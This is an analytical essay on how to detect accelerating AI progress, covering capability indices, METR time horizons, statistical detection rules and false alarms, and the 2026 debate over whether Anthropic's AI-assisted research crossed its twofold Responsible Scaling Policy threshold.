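A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. A single benchmark can't show a long trend, because models often go from failing most of it to passing most of it within a year or two. Nearly every model scores close to 0% before that period, and nearly every new model scores close to 100% after it.

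Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many benchmarks into one long series. Their method gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. It then finds the values that best fit

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The best models have gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. At that rate, the best score on a benchmark with a slope of 2 would rise from 50% to 75%, 90% and 96% over the next three years. The score flattens out while the capability estimate keeps climbing at the same rate. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

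The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the **Epoch Capabilities Index** (ECI), on a scale where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166. The model scored 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone and 164 on software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. The six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and software scores equals four or five months of progress at recent rates, so the choice of benchmarks matters a good deal. Someone watching for AI R&D automation would probably want to weight software more heavily than mathematics.

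The index's readings can be revised, like unemployment figures, because the index is a single joint estimate and a new score for one model can slightly change the estimates for all the others. Difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

A company could also raise its index score by training its models for the tests. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies publicise with benchmarks that they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the publicised benchmarks, equivalent to two to three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. The comparison covers models released up to 2025, when no law attached consequences to the index.

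### Time horizons

METR measures capability in human working time. A model's **time horizon** is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculated it for 228 software tasks. Several engineers attempted each task against the clock, typically about four of them, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's value. Each AI model then attempted the tasks repeatedly, and METR fitted a curve for the probability $p$ that the model completes a task of length $t$:

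$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

At $p = 0.5$ the left side is zero, so the time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. With $\alpha = 4$, $\beta = 0.5$ and time in minutes, it is 256 minutes, a little over four hours. The same model would have an 80% horizon of less than 40 minutes, so headlines about "four-hour tasks" can mislead. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a time horizon of about 4 minutes.

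The index and the time horizon agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with their capability estimate, with the line accounting for 85% of the variation between models. A year's gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so the horizon doubles roughly every four months. Exponential growth in the horizon therefore corresponds to normal progress on the index, and an acceleration would mean that the doubling time gets shorter.

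Nguyen and Fithian question whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

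This could mislead a change-detection rule. While the best models are crossing the easy stretch, small gains in ability raise their horizons a lot. Horizon growth then slows once they leave it. A monitor would see an acceleration followed by a slowdown even if ability had grown steadily. The best models probably left the stretch around the end of 2024, so the effect may have inflated horizon growth during 2024 but can't explain the fast growth since then. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

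*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human timings could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, which is what a monitor of acceleration needs. An error that grows with task length would affect it, for example if METR had hired stronger engineers for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check for this.

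### A detection rule tested on simulated data

Ho and colleagues also tested whether a capability index would reveal an acceleration. They simulated years of AI models whose capability rose at a constant rate until a chosen date, then two, four or eight times as fast, with a random error for each model. They scored each model on a quarter of the benchmarks, rebuilt the index from the scores alone, and fitted a line with one bend to the leading models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the **slope ratio**, the slope after the bend divided by the slope before it, exceeded a threshold.

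With moderate noise, this procedure detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it eightfold made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

The figure of 4.1 is close to the factor of $8^{2/3} = 4$ that theory predicts for an eightfold increase in noise when the errors are in levels. The simulation's errors were of this kind, because each model's score was off by a random amount that had no effect on later models. If progress itself were irregular, so that a lucky month raised the index permanently, the delay under the simple logarithmic law would be 64 times as long rather than four times. A detection time of two to three months is therefore best read as what a monitor could achieve if all the noise came from measurement.

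The size of the acceleration made little difference to how quickly it was detected. By the same theory, a monitor should detect a fourfold pace in about half the time it takes to detect a doubling, and an eightfold pace in about a quarter. In the simulations, the fourfold acceleration was only slightly quicker to detect than the doubling or the eightfold acceleration. One possible reason is that the procedure needs several new leading models before it can fit a slope, however steep the slope is. Another is that the simulated benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. After an eightfold acceleration, models would soon score above 95% on nearly all of them, and the simulation discards scores that high.

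The procedure's weakness is its false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window.

The 38% appears to be the share of simulated series in which the procedure wrongly found an acceleration, not a rate per year. If each series stood for one year of monitoring, it would correspond to a false alarm about every two years. If each stood for five years, it would correspond to about one every ten years, the standard used in the worked example. If the procedure ran only once on each series, a monitor who repeated it every month would raise more false alarms than 38% suggests, just as repeating a significance test raises the chance of a false positive.

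The 38% is the share of series without a real acceleration that the procedure flags anyway, and the share of alarms that are false can be higher. If 20 of 100 series contained a real acceleration and the procedure caught them all, it would also wrongly flag about 30 of the other 80, so about 60% of its alarms would be false.

The quick detection and the frequent false alarms probably have the same cause. Two or three months after a bend, the new slope is estimated from only a handful of models, so it varies widely and can easily pass a threshold by chance. The procedure also picks the bend that fits best, which makes false alarms more likely. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. They suggest that sequential testing methods might do better.

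A rough calculation supports them. In their example settings, a model's random error is about as large as one or two months of normal progress. By the yardstick for one false alarm in ten years, a rule that adds up log-likelihood ratios would collect enough evidence of a doubling in three or four months, given the normal trend and one independent reading a month. That is nearly as fast as the bent-line procedure, and the monitor chooses the false-alarm rate in advance. The rule would do worse in practice, because the normal trend has to be estimated.

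### The break of 2024

On real data, Ho and colleagues' procedure located a break in April 2024, when the slope of the index rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a ratio of 1.95, just under their threshold of 2, so the most widely accepted acceleration in recent AI progress did not count as an acceleration. METR's time horizons had shown a similar change, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four, a ratio of 1.75. The index doesn't use human working time, so the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found can't fully explain the break.

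The usual explanation for the bend is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated bend, so either something else had already sped up progress or the estimated date is wrong. A wrong date would be unsurprising, because if reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, a line that can bend but not jump has to bend early to fit them.

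AI capabilities evidently jumped. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, on four measures of capability. The analysts fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the following months, then added another data point and repeated the process. This guards against favoring curves that fit the past well only because they are flexible.

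Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure, an index built from a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained for. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, too little to reveal a break reliably. When any indicator shows no acceleration, the result means little unless we know how likely the indicator was to detect one if it was happening.

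The comparison shows that the pace changed, but not what kind of change it was. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two straight lines, but they imply very different futures. The two straight lines imply that progress moved to a faster constant pace and would stay there, while a hyperbola implies that the pace keeps rising without limit. Epoch AI concludes that the data can't determine a growth rate, so a government couldn't use them to tell a takeoff from a one-time improvement in training.

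Hindsight also helped, because the best model in the comparison separates reasoning AI systems from non-reasoning ones, a distinction nobody monitoring the index in early 2024 could have drawn. Ho and colleagues published their estimate about 20 months after the bend, and Epoch AI's comparison came out two years after it. Both would probably have been far too late in a takeoff.

The public index rose 20 points in the 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and 16 points in the year or so between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Two gaps between individual models are weak evidence, but they show no sign of another doubling. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic doubled after October 2025 relies partly on AECI, the company's internal version of the index. A monitor with only the public figures might have had no reason to escalate.

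### Counting discoveries

Benchmarks are artificial, so METR has also looked for acceleration in what people and AI systems discover. *How much has discovery accelerated?* uses data up to August 2026 to compare the rate of discovery before and after January 2026 in computer security, mathematics and algorithm optimisation.

Security showed by far the sharpest rise. The developers of OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Microsoft disclosed vulnerabilities at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate, though only 1.3% of them were credited to AI.

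A monitor would have to be careful with these counts, because companies have spent heavily on AI searches for vulnerabilities, and more searching finds more flaws even if the tools are no better. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used grew by only 10% in half a year, while total disclosures grew by 45%. That could mean many of the new finds are minor, or that attacks come later.

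Mathematics had probably accelerated too, but the evidence was hard to interpret. Submissions of new papers in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but that count measures writing as much as discovery. AI had helped to solve three problems on well-known lists of open questions, too few to estimate a rate. Such problems are solved so rarely that counting solutions would be a very slow way to detect an acceleration.

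In optimisation, METR followed seven long-running series and found no clear acceleration in any. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has improved by about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no recent change in that rate. Optimisation resembles AI research more closely than finding security flaws does, so this is the most relevant of the three results. In another of the series, people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI is credited with five contributions, but they account for a fairly small share of the progress.

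The result supports only limited conclusions. One series gets a single reading a year and another hasn't changed since October 2023, so neither could have shown a change that began in January. Companies also have strong reasons to keep improvements to their training methods secret, and Anthropic restricts how far its public models will help with building advanced AI, so the public record could stay flat even if progress inside the laboratories doubled.

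### A plateau that did not arrive

Not everyone saw acceleration in the same data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted METR's time horizons with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, and estimated that its steepest point, after which growth slows, was in June 2025. The paper also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying model's abilities and one for the gains from reasoning. In that model, the underlying abilities reached their steepest point in November 2024, and reasoning would reach its own in June 2026.

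A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the steepest point, so the single curve allowed horizons to at most double after June 2025. They have grown far more than that. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the longest measured horizon in January 2026 at about five hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, roughly eight times as long. METR changed its set of tasks in the meantime, so the comparison isn't exact, but no reasonable correction would bring a factor of eight below two.

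Under the two-part model, horizons can double only about once more after June 2026. They have been doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that rate they would have passed this limit by October. The rate is an average over a longer period, so it might not reflect a very recent slowdown, but there is no sign of one.

Ge and colleagues said they were not making a firm forecast but wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and they were right on that narrower point. Their sigmoid fitted the data available to them much better than an exponential did, partly because they measured errors in hours instead of in doublings. In hours, the few most recent models dominate the fit, and an error of 10 minutes on GPT-4 hardly affects it. Two months later, Epoch AI used the logarithm of the horizon and found acceleration in much of the same data. A regulator should therefore fix an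 indicator's scale before monitoring starts, because the choice of scale can determine whether the pace appears to be rising or falling.

### Better models are harder to measure

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. Cotra had described part of the problem in March, which was that METR had few very long tasks and only guesses at how long many of them would take a person. METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

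The interval covers more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of normal progress, and the noise is growing when a monitor most needs it to shrink. If each month brought one independent reading with an error of that size, detecting a doubled pace would take about seven months under the theory for errors in levels, compared with three if the error equaled one month's progress. The true delay might be shorter, because models that take the same tests share some of their errors, and shared errors partly cancel out when the slope is calculated.

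METR has responded by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports much weaker results on open-ended work. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks have no answer key, so human experts have to judge the results, which is slow and adds noise.

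A similar gap appears in ordinary work. Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of them, not even the two models at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from the ECI with figures that OpenAI and Google had reported from their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

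A constant ratio of 33 would not affect a monitor tracking growth rates, but Naam also finds that the gap is widening. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. If Naam is right, an index built on tasks with checkable answers will exaggerate the pace of progress in research, where much of the work can't be checked automatically. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its three accelerating measures, which consist mostly of programming and mathematics.

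### Research inputs and research results

Capability indices, time horizons and counts of discoveries all measure the results of research. A monitor can instead measure its inputs, such as the share of the work that AI does. At Anthropic, the share that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months, a change large enough to see without a statistical test.

Input indicators also change first. AI has to do the research that leads to a better model, and the company then has to train, test and release that model before the public index changes. Discoveries can take even longer to show up. Microsoft's vulnerabilities, for example, enter the record only when the company fixes and discloses them.

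Inputs have to change a lot before results change much, so an acceleration shows up in inputs even further ahead of results. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace takes four to nine times the research labour. The table applies the assumptions behind the ninefold figure to smaller increases as well. The last column gives the average detection delay for the CUSUM from the worked example, at a rate of one false alarm every ten years.

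| Research labour multiplied by | Overall pace of progress | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 times normal | 47 months |
| 4 | 1.5 times normal | 17 months |
| 9 | 2 times normal | 6.4 months |

When AI has doubled a laboratory's effective research labour, someone monitoring its results has almost nothing to detect. By the time the change in results is clear, effective research labour may have risen ninefold.

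An input indicator, such as the share of work AI does under high-level supervision, can rise without any acceleration. AI might take over the easiest quarter of the work while a shortage of computing power still holds up experiments, or it might do extra work that nobody would have paid a person to do. A company could also change its definition of "high-level supervision". In each case the share would rise but the pace would stay the same, so a regulator who ordered a halt because of the rise would have raised a false alarm.

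The share can also understate AI's effect. If AI took over 26% of the work and had no other effect, Amdahl's law implies that research labour would become about 1.35 times as productive, and the overall pace would rise by only 8%. The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report and the doubled pace that METR found are both far larger. Either these figures are much too high or most of the gain comes from the other 74% of the work, where AI helps people who still supervise it closely, and the share alone can't show which.

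Inputs are also harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can rerun a benchmark on a public model, but the share of research done by AI comes from the company's own records. METR had unusual access, but it could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative because Anthropic redacted it. GovAI wants auditors inside the leading companies. It also wants the companies to report the extent of automation, the pace of progress, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions.

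Inputs move early but can rise harmlessly, so they are better suited to triggering an inspection than a halt. Results arrive later but are closer to what a halt is meant to prevent, so they are better evidence for the more disruptive steps. A steep rise in the AI share of research with no change in the index is hard to interpret. It could mean that bottlenecks are absorbing the gain, or that the gain is real and the index hasn't caught up. More months of the same two series would separate these explanations slowly, but an inspector could do it sooner by measuring the company's unreleased models.

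## The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's twofold threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that AI had sped up its research enough to meet the company's own safety threshold. Three months earlier, it had told the public that the speed-up was still too small. Between the two statements, METR examined the company's records and estimated, with wide uncertainty, that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before. This is the closest anyone has come to monitoring for an AI acceleration as it happened.

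### What the threshold requires

The threshold is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company plans to take as its models become more capable. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, doesn't seem close to that.

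The dispute concerns the other way, which has three conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which capabilities improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at baseline. It must be plausible that automating research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that continuing the trend would produce even greater acceleration.

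Each of these conditions affects how soon an alarm can be raised. If Anthropic measures progress over a rolling twelve months, a pace that suddenly doubles doesn't meet the threshold until a year later, because the total still includes months at the old pace. A pace that triples would meet it after six months. If the policy refers to the current rate instead, the company can act as soon as it trusts its estimate of that rate.

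Anthropic's baseline has two parts, the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to research and the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. The second part is stricter than it looks because the fastest stretch on record was probably partly lucky. In the running example, the average gain over a year has a standard error of 0.29, so the best of three normal years averages about 1.24 units a month instead of 1, and twice that is about 2.5. After a true doubling, the next year would pass the test only about one time in six. The problem is smaller if most of the noise is measurement error, since slopes are then easier to estimate.

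By contrast, the condition about causes is lenient, because a monitor only has to find AI automation plausible and can do so long before the data rule out hiring or a new training method as the cause. The condition about continuing acceleration is meant to exclude one-time improvements, but Epoch AI's comparison of growth curves suggests that capability data alone can't establish whether progress will keep accelerating.

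The words "or expect" let Anthropic escalate based on a forecast. This is still a stopping rule, because a forecast uses only what the company knows so far. But nobody can calculate how often such a rule would give false alarms.

### From February to August

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but considered the published evidence inadequate. That evidence included a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it. It recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*,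 Anthropic was already monitoring internally for signs of acceleration but did not publish the evidence.

The next sign came from AECI, Anthropic's version of the public capability index. A straight line fitted to the scores of eight of the company's leading models, up to Opus 4.6, rose by 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only 1 point above the line, within the margin of error.

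Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence against an acceleration than it seems. It was less capable than Mythos Preview, so it did not advance Anthropic's frontier and was not used to calculate the slope ratio. But it shows that whatever made Mythos Preview more capable had not done the same for every new model. If Mythos Preview was a larger model, that could explain the pattern as well as faster research could.

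Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), published in mid-August and covering February to July, lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI R&D among the changes to the company's policy since the previous report. Revising a threshold while the readings are coming in makes the rule's error rates impossible to calculate, even though a company may have good reasons for the revision.

The report acknowledged that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the report also said Claude wrote a large majority of the code going into the company's production systems. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for its models.

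The private version of the report was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 amounts to about 11 days of progress at the old pace, far less than any of the measurements could detect.

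In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. But Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

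METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that until then, most details about the technology and its risks had come from the AI companies themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

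The assessment, published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3. Several figures lie behind this judgement:

| Analysis | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025, main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
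| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

Brinsa explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Different assumptions produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. More data of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval but might not narrow this range. The confidence interval is also too narrow if METR chose October 2025 because the data seemed to bend there.

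METR offered two explanations for the ratio of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the acceleration was an artefact. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could similarly exaggerate the ratio.

METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

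Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind that 80%, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. The redacted evidence may not be decisive, however. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

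The arrangement also limited METR's independence. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

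### One jump or a steeper slope

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. Mowshowitz argues that this explanation no longer fits once the unreleased models are included.

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reads the new trend on METR's chart as about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old pace, the old pace was about 15 points a year, and the gap between the two lines grows by about 1.1 points a month. After five months the gap is 5.8 points, the same as a single jump the size of Mythos Preview's, so the result of a model from around that time would fit both explanations. By October 2026 the steeper line would be nearly 14 points above the old trend, while a single jump would still leave progress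 only 5.8 points above it.

A monitor therefore needs models from well after the jump to distinguish between the explanations, and the newest models are those a laboratory has not yet released. METR also had the date each model became available to most employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

These extra models provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. dprkay thinks two of the unreleased models on the chart may be different versions of public models, built from the same initial training. If so, their errors would be related to those of the public models, and they shouldn't count as independent readings.

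A mixed explanation is also possible. dprkay used an AI model to redraw METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later gave a ratio of 1.69. These are rough refits by one person, but both ratios are below the twofold threshold. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times normal for much of 2026 and reached twice normal only recently.

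### The same break at different laboratories

In response to METR's assessment, nostalgebraist (2024) raised a more fundamental objection, accepting that the slope doubled but disputing the cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, compares OpenAI's public index scores with Anthropic's. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it roughly doubled too. The industry frontier never moved at four times its original pace, because each company sped up once and Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI.

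nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have gained from large-scale training in reasoning a year or so after OpenAI did. If so, its doubled pace would be a one-time improvement and would not by itself lead to further acceleration. nostalgebraist also says that Anthropic's break is visible in public data, which is compatible with Mowshowitz's point. Public scores can show that something changed without showing whether it was a jump or a new slope.

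The result also depends on whose progress sets the baseline. Anthropic's new pace is about twice the baseline if "fastest extended progress" means Anthropic's own, but well under twice if it includes other companies' progress since the 2024 break, when Epoch AI's public index began rising almost twice as fast. This difference may partly explain METR's ratio of 1.4 with all developers included.

Growth in combined figures can also speed up when no single company has accelerated. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* uses revenue as an example. OpenAI's has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total growth rises as Anthropic's share does. A monitor who tracks only the industry's best model could mistake a change of leader for an acceleration, and should track each laboratory separately.

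METR's evidence against a late-arriving training method may have been redacted. With public data, the best test is to watch Anthropic's slope over time. It should settle at about twice its old value if the improvement was a one-time change, and keep rising if there is a feedback loop. Evidence of a slowly rising pace builds up late, so the two could look alike for many months.

### Where thirteen months went

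METR's finding came out about 13 months after the estimated break in October 2025:

| Period | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated break to the models of 15 July | October 2025 to mid-July 2026 | about 9 months |
| Until METR's work at Anthropic began | 15 July to 12 August | 4 weeks |
| METR's investigation | 12 August to 29 October | 11 weeks |
| Until publication | 29 October to 5 November | 1 week |

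Some of the delay in the first nine months was unavoidable. Suppose the old trend is known and each model's AECI score has an independent error of 2 points. By the yardstick for one false alarm in ten years, a monitor would need about four months to detect the steeper slope with one new model a month, or six months with one every three months. Anthropic had only eight models to estimate the old trend from, which would have lengthened the delay.

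Access and publication account for only about five weeks of METR's delay, but for much more of the delay facing outsiders without METR's access. METR itself previously had narrower access. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 for a summary published in September, it relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores supplied by Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It could also test the model for ten business days. An evaluator with standing access to AECI scores could have started on the question in the spring.

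If statistical detection needed about five months, and access and publication took a little over one, then judgement took some six or seven. At most part of that time was hesitation. Mythos Preview's score was above the old trend by nearly three times the assumed error, which alone was strong evidence of some change. Anthropic then had to determine what kind of change it was and whether AI had caused it, which takes longer than raising an alarm.

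This division depends on the break being in October 2025. If dprkay is right that the pace reached 2 only recently, the finding came quite soon after the change that mattered for the threshold, and METR's comparison of two long periods would have blended a smaller acceleration with a larger one.

A regulator could have saved much of the time by separating the decision to inspect from the decision to respond more disruptively. Mythos Preview could have triggered an inspection to establish the cause and size of the change before anyone considered a more disruptive response. Instead, METR's investigation began only after the private estimate had nearly reached the threshold.

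### A threshold of exactly 2

METR's main estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold of 2, but its confidence interval extends well above 2. Treating the interval as a spread of likely values gives roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2, not counting the uncertainty the interval leaves out. The policy as Zinner and Cotra describe it doesn't specify how confident Anthropic must be.

That omission makes a large difference. If future intervals have the same proportions as this one, three possible rules would require very different estimates:

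| Rule | Estimate needed to escalate |
|---|---|
| Escalate if the whole interval is above 2 | about 2.5 |
| Escalate if the best estimate is at least 2 | 2 |
| Escalate unless the whole interval is below 2 | about 1.4 |

An estimate of 1.9 would trigger only the third. Two people who agreed on every number in METR's assessment could still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, if one required proof that it had and the other required proof that it had not.

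Choosing a different baseline can also move the estimate across the threshold, even when the old trend differs by less than two points a year. Dividing dprkay's 29 points a year by the 13.6 in Anthropic's earlier fit gives 2.1, though this comparison is rough because the index's scale may have shifted between the two fits.

Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is reasonable if the comparison is with the fastest earlier pace and "about twice" is close enough. The policy also compares the actual pace with the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and that ratio is lower. If the pace is 1.9 times normal and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times normal, and the actual pace is about 1.6 times that. If the policy requires a doubling on both comparisons, METR's central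 figures don't meet it.

A more precise estimate would take a long time to get. When the errors are in levels, the error in a slope shrinks with the 3/2 power of time, so halving the uncertainty from 12 months of data requires about 19 months of data in total, which means waiting until May 2027. At twice the old pace, the seven extra months would bring as much progress as 14 months at the old pace. If the true ratio is very close to 2, even a much narrower interval would include 2.

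A better threshold would use two numbers, like the inspector's test of whether AI does 50% or 60% of a company's projects. The policy could, for example, call for a response if the ratio is probably above 2, no response if it is probably below 1.5, and more measurement otherwise. It should also set an acceptable rate of false alarms.

People can also wrongly conclude that a threshold has been crossed because they measured the wrong quantity. Kwa (2026) argues that Anthropic's researchers became more than twice as productive, on the evidence that contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. That argument assumes that the code was of similar quality and length, and others at METR disagree with its conclusion. Even if Kwa is right, Anthropic's policy explicitly distinguishes researchers' productivity from the overall rate of progress, which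 rises much less than research labour does.

### Meeting the threshold by expectation

Anthropic settled the matter, at least formally, without first observing a doubling. Zinner compares three versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the version of 2 November, it said that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, it said that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

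The day before, Anthropic had published its safety documentation for Mythos 5.2, in which it stated that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected progress. But outsiders can't tell from them how large the present acceleration is. Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts for future models were among the material that METR saw but could not publish.

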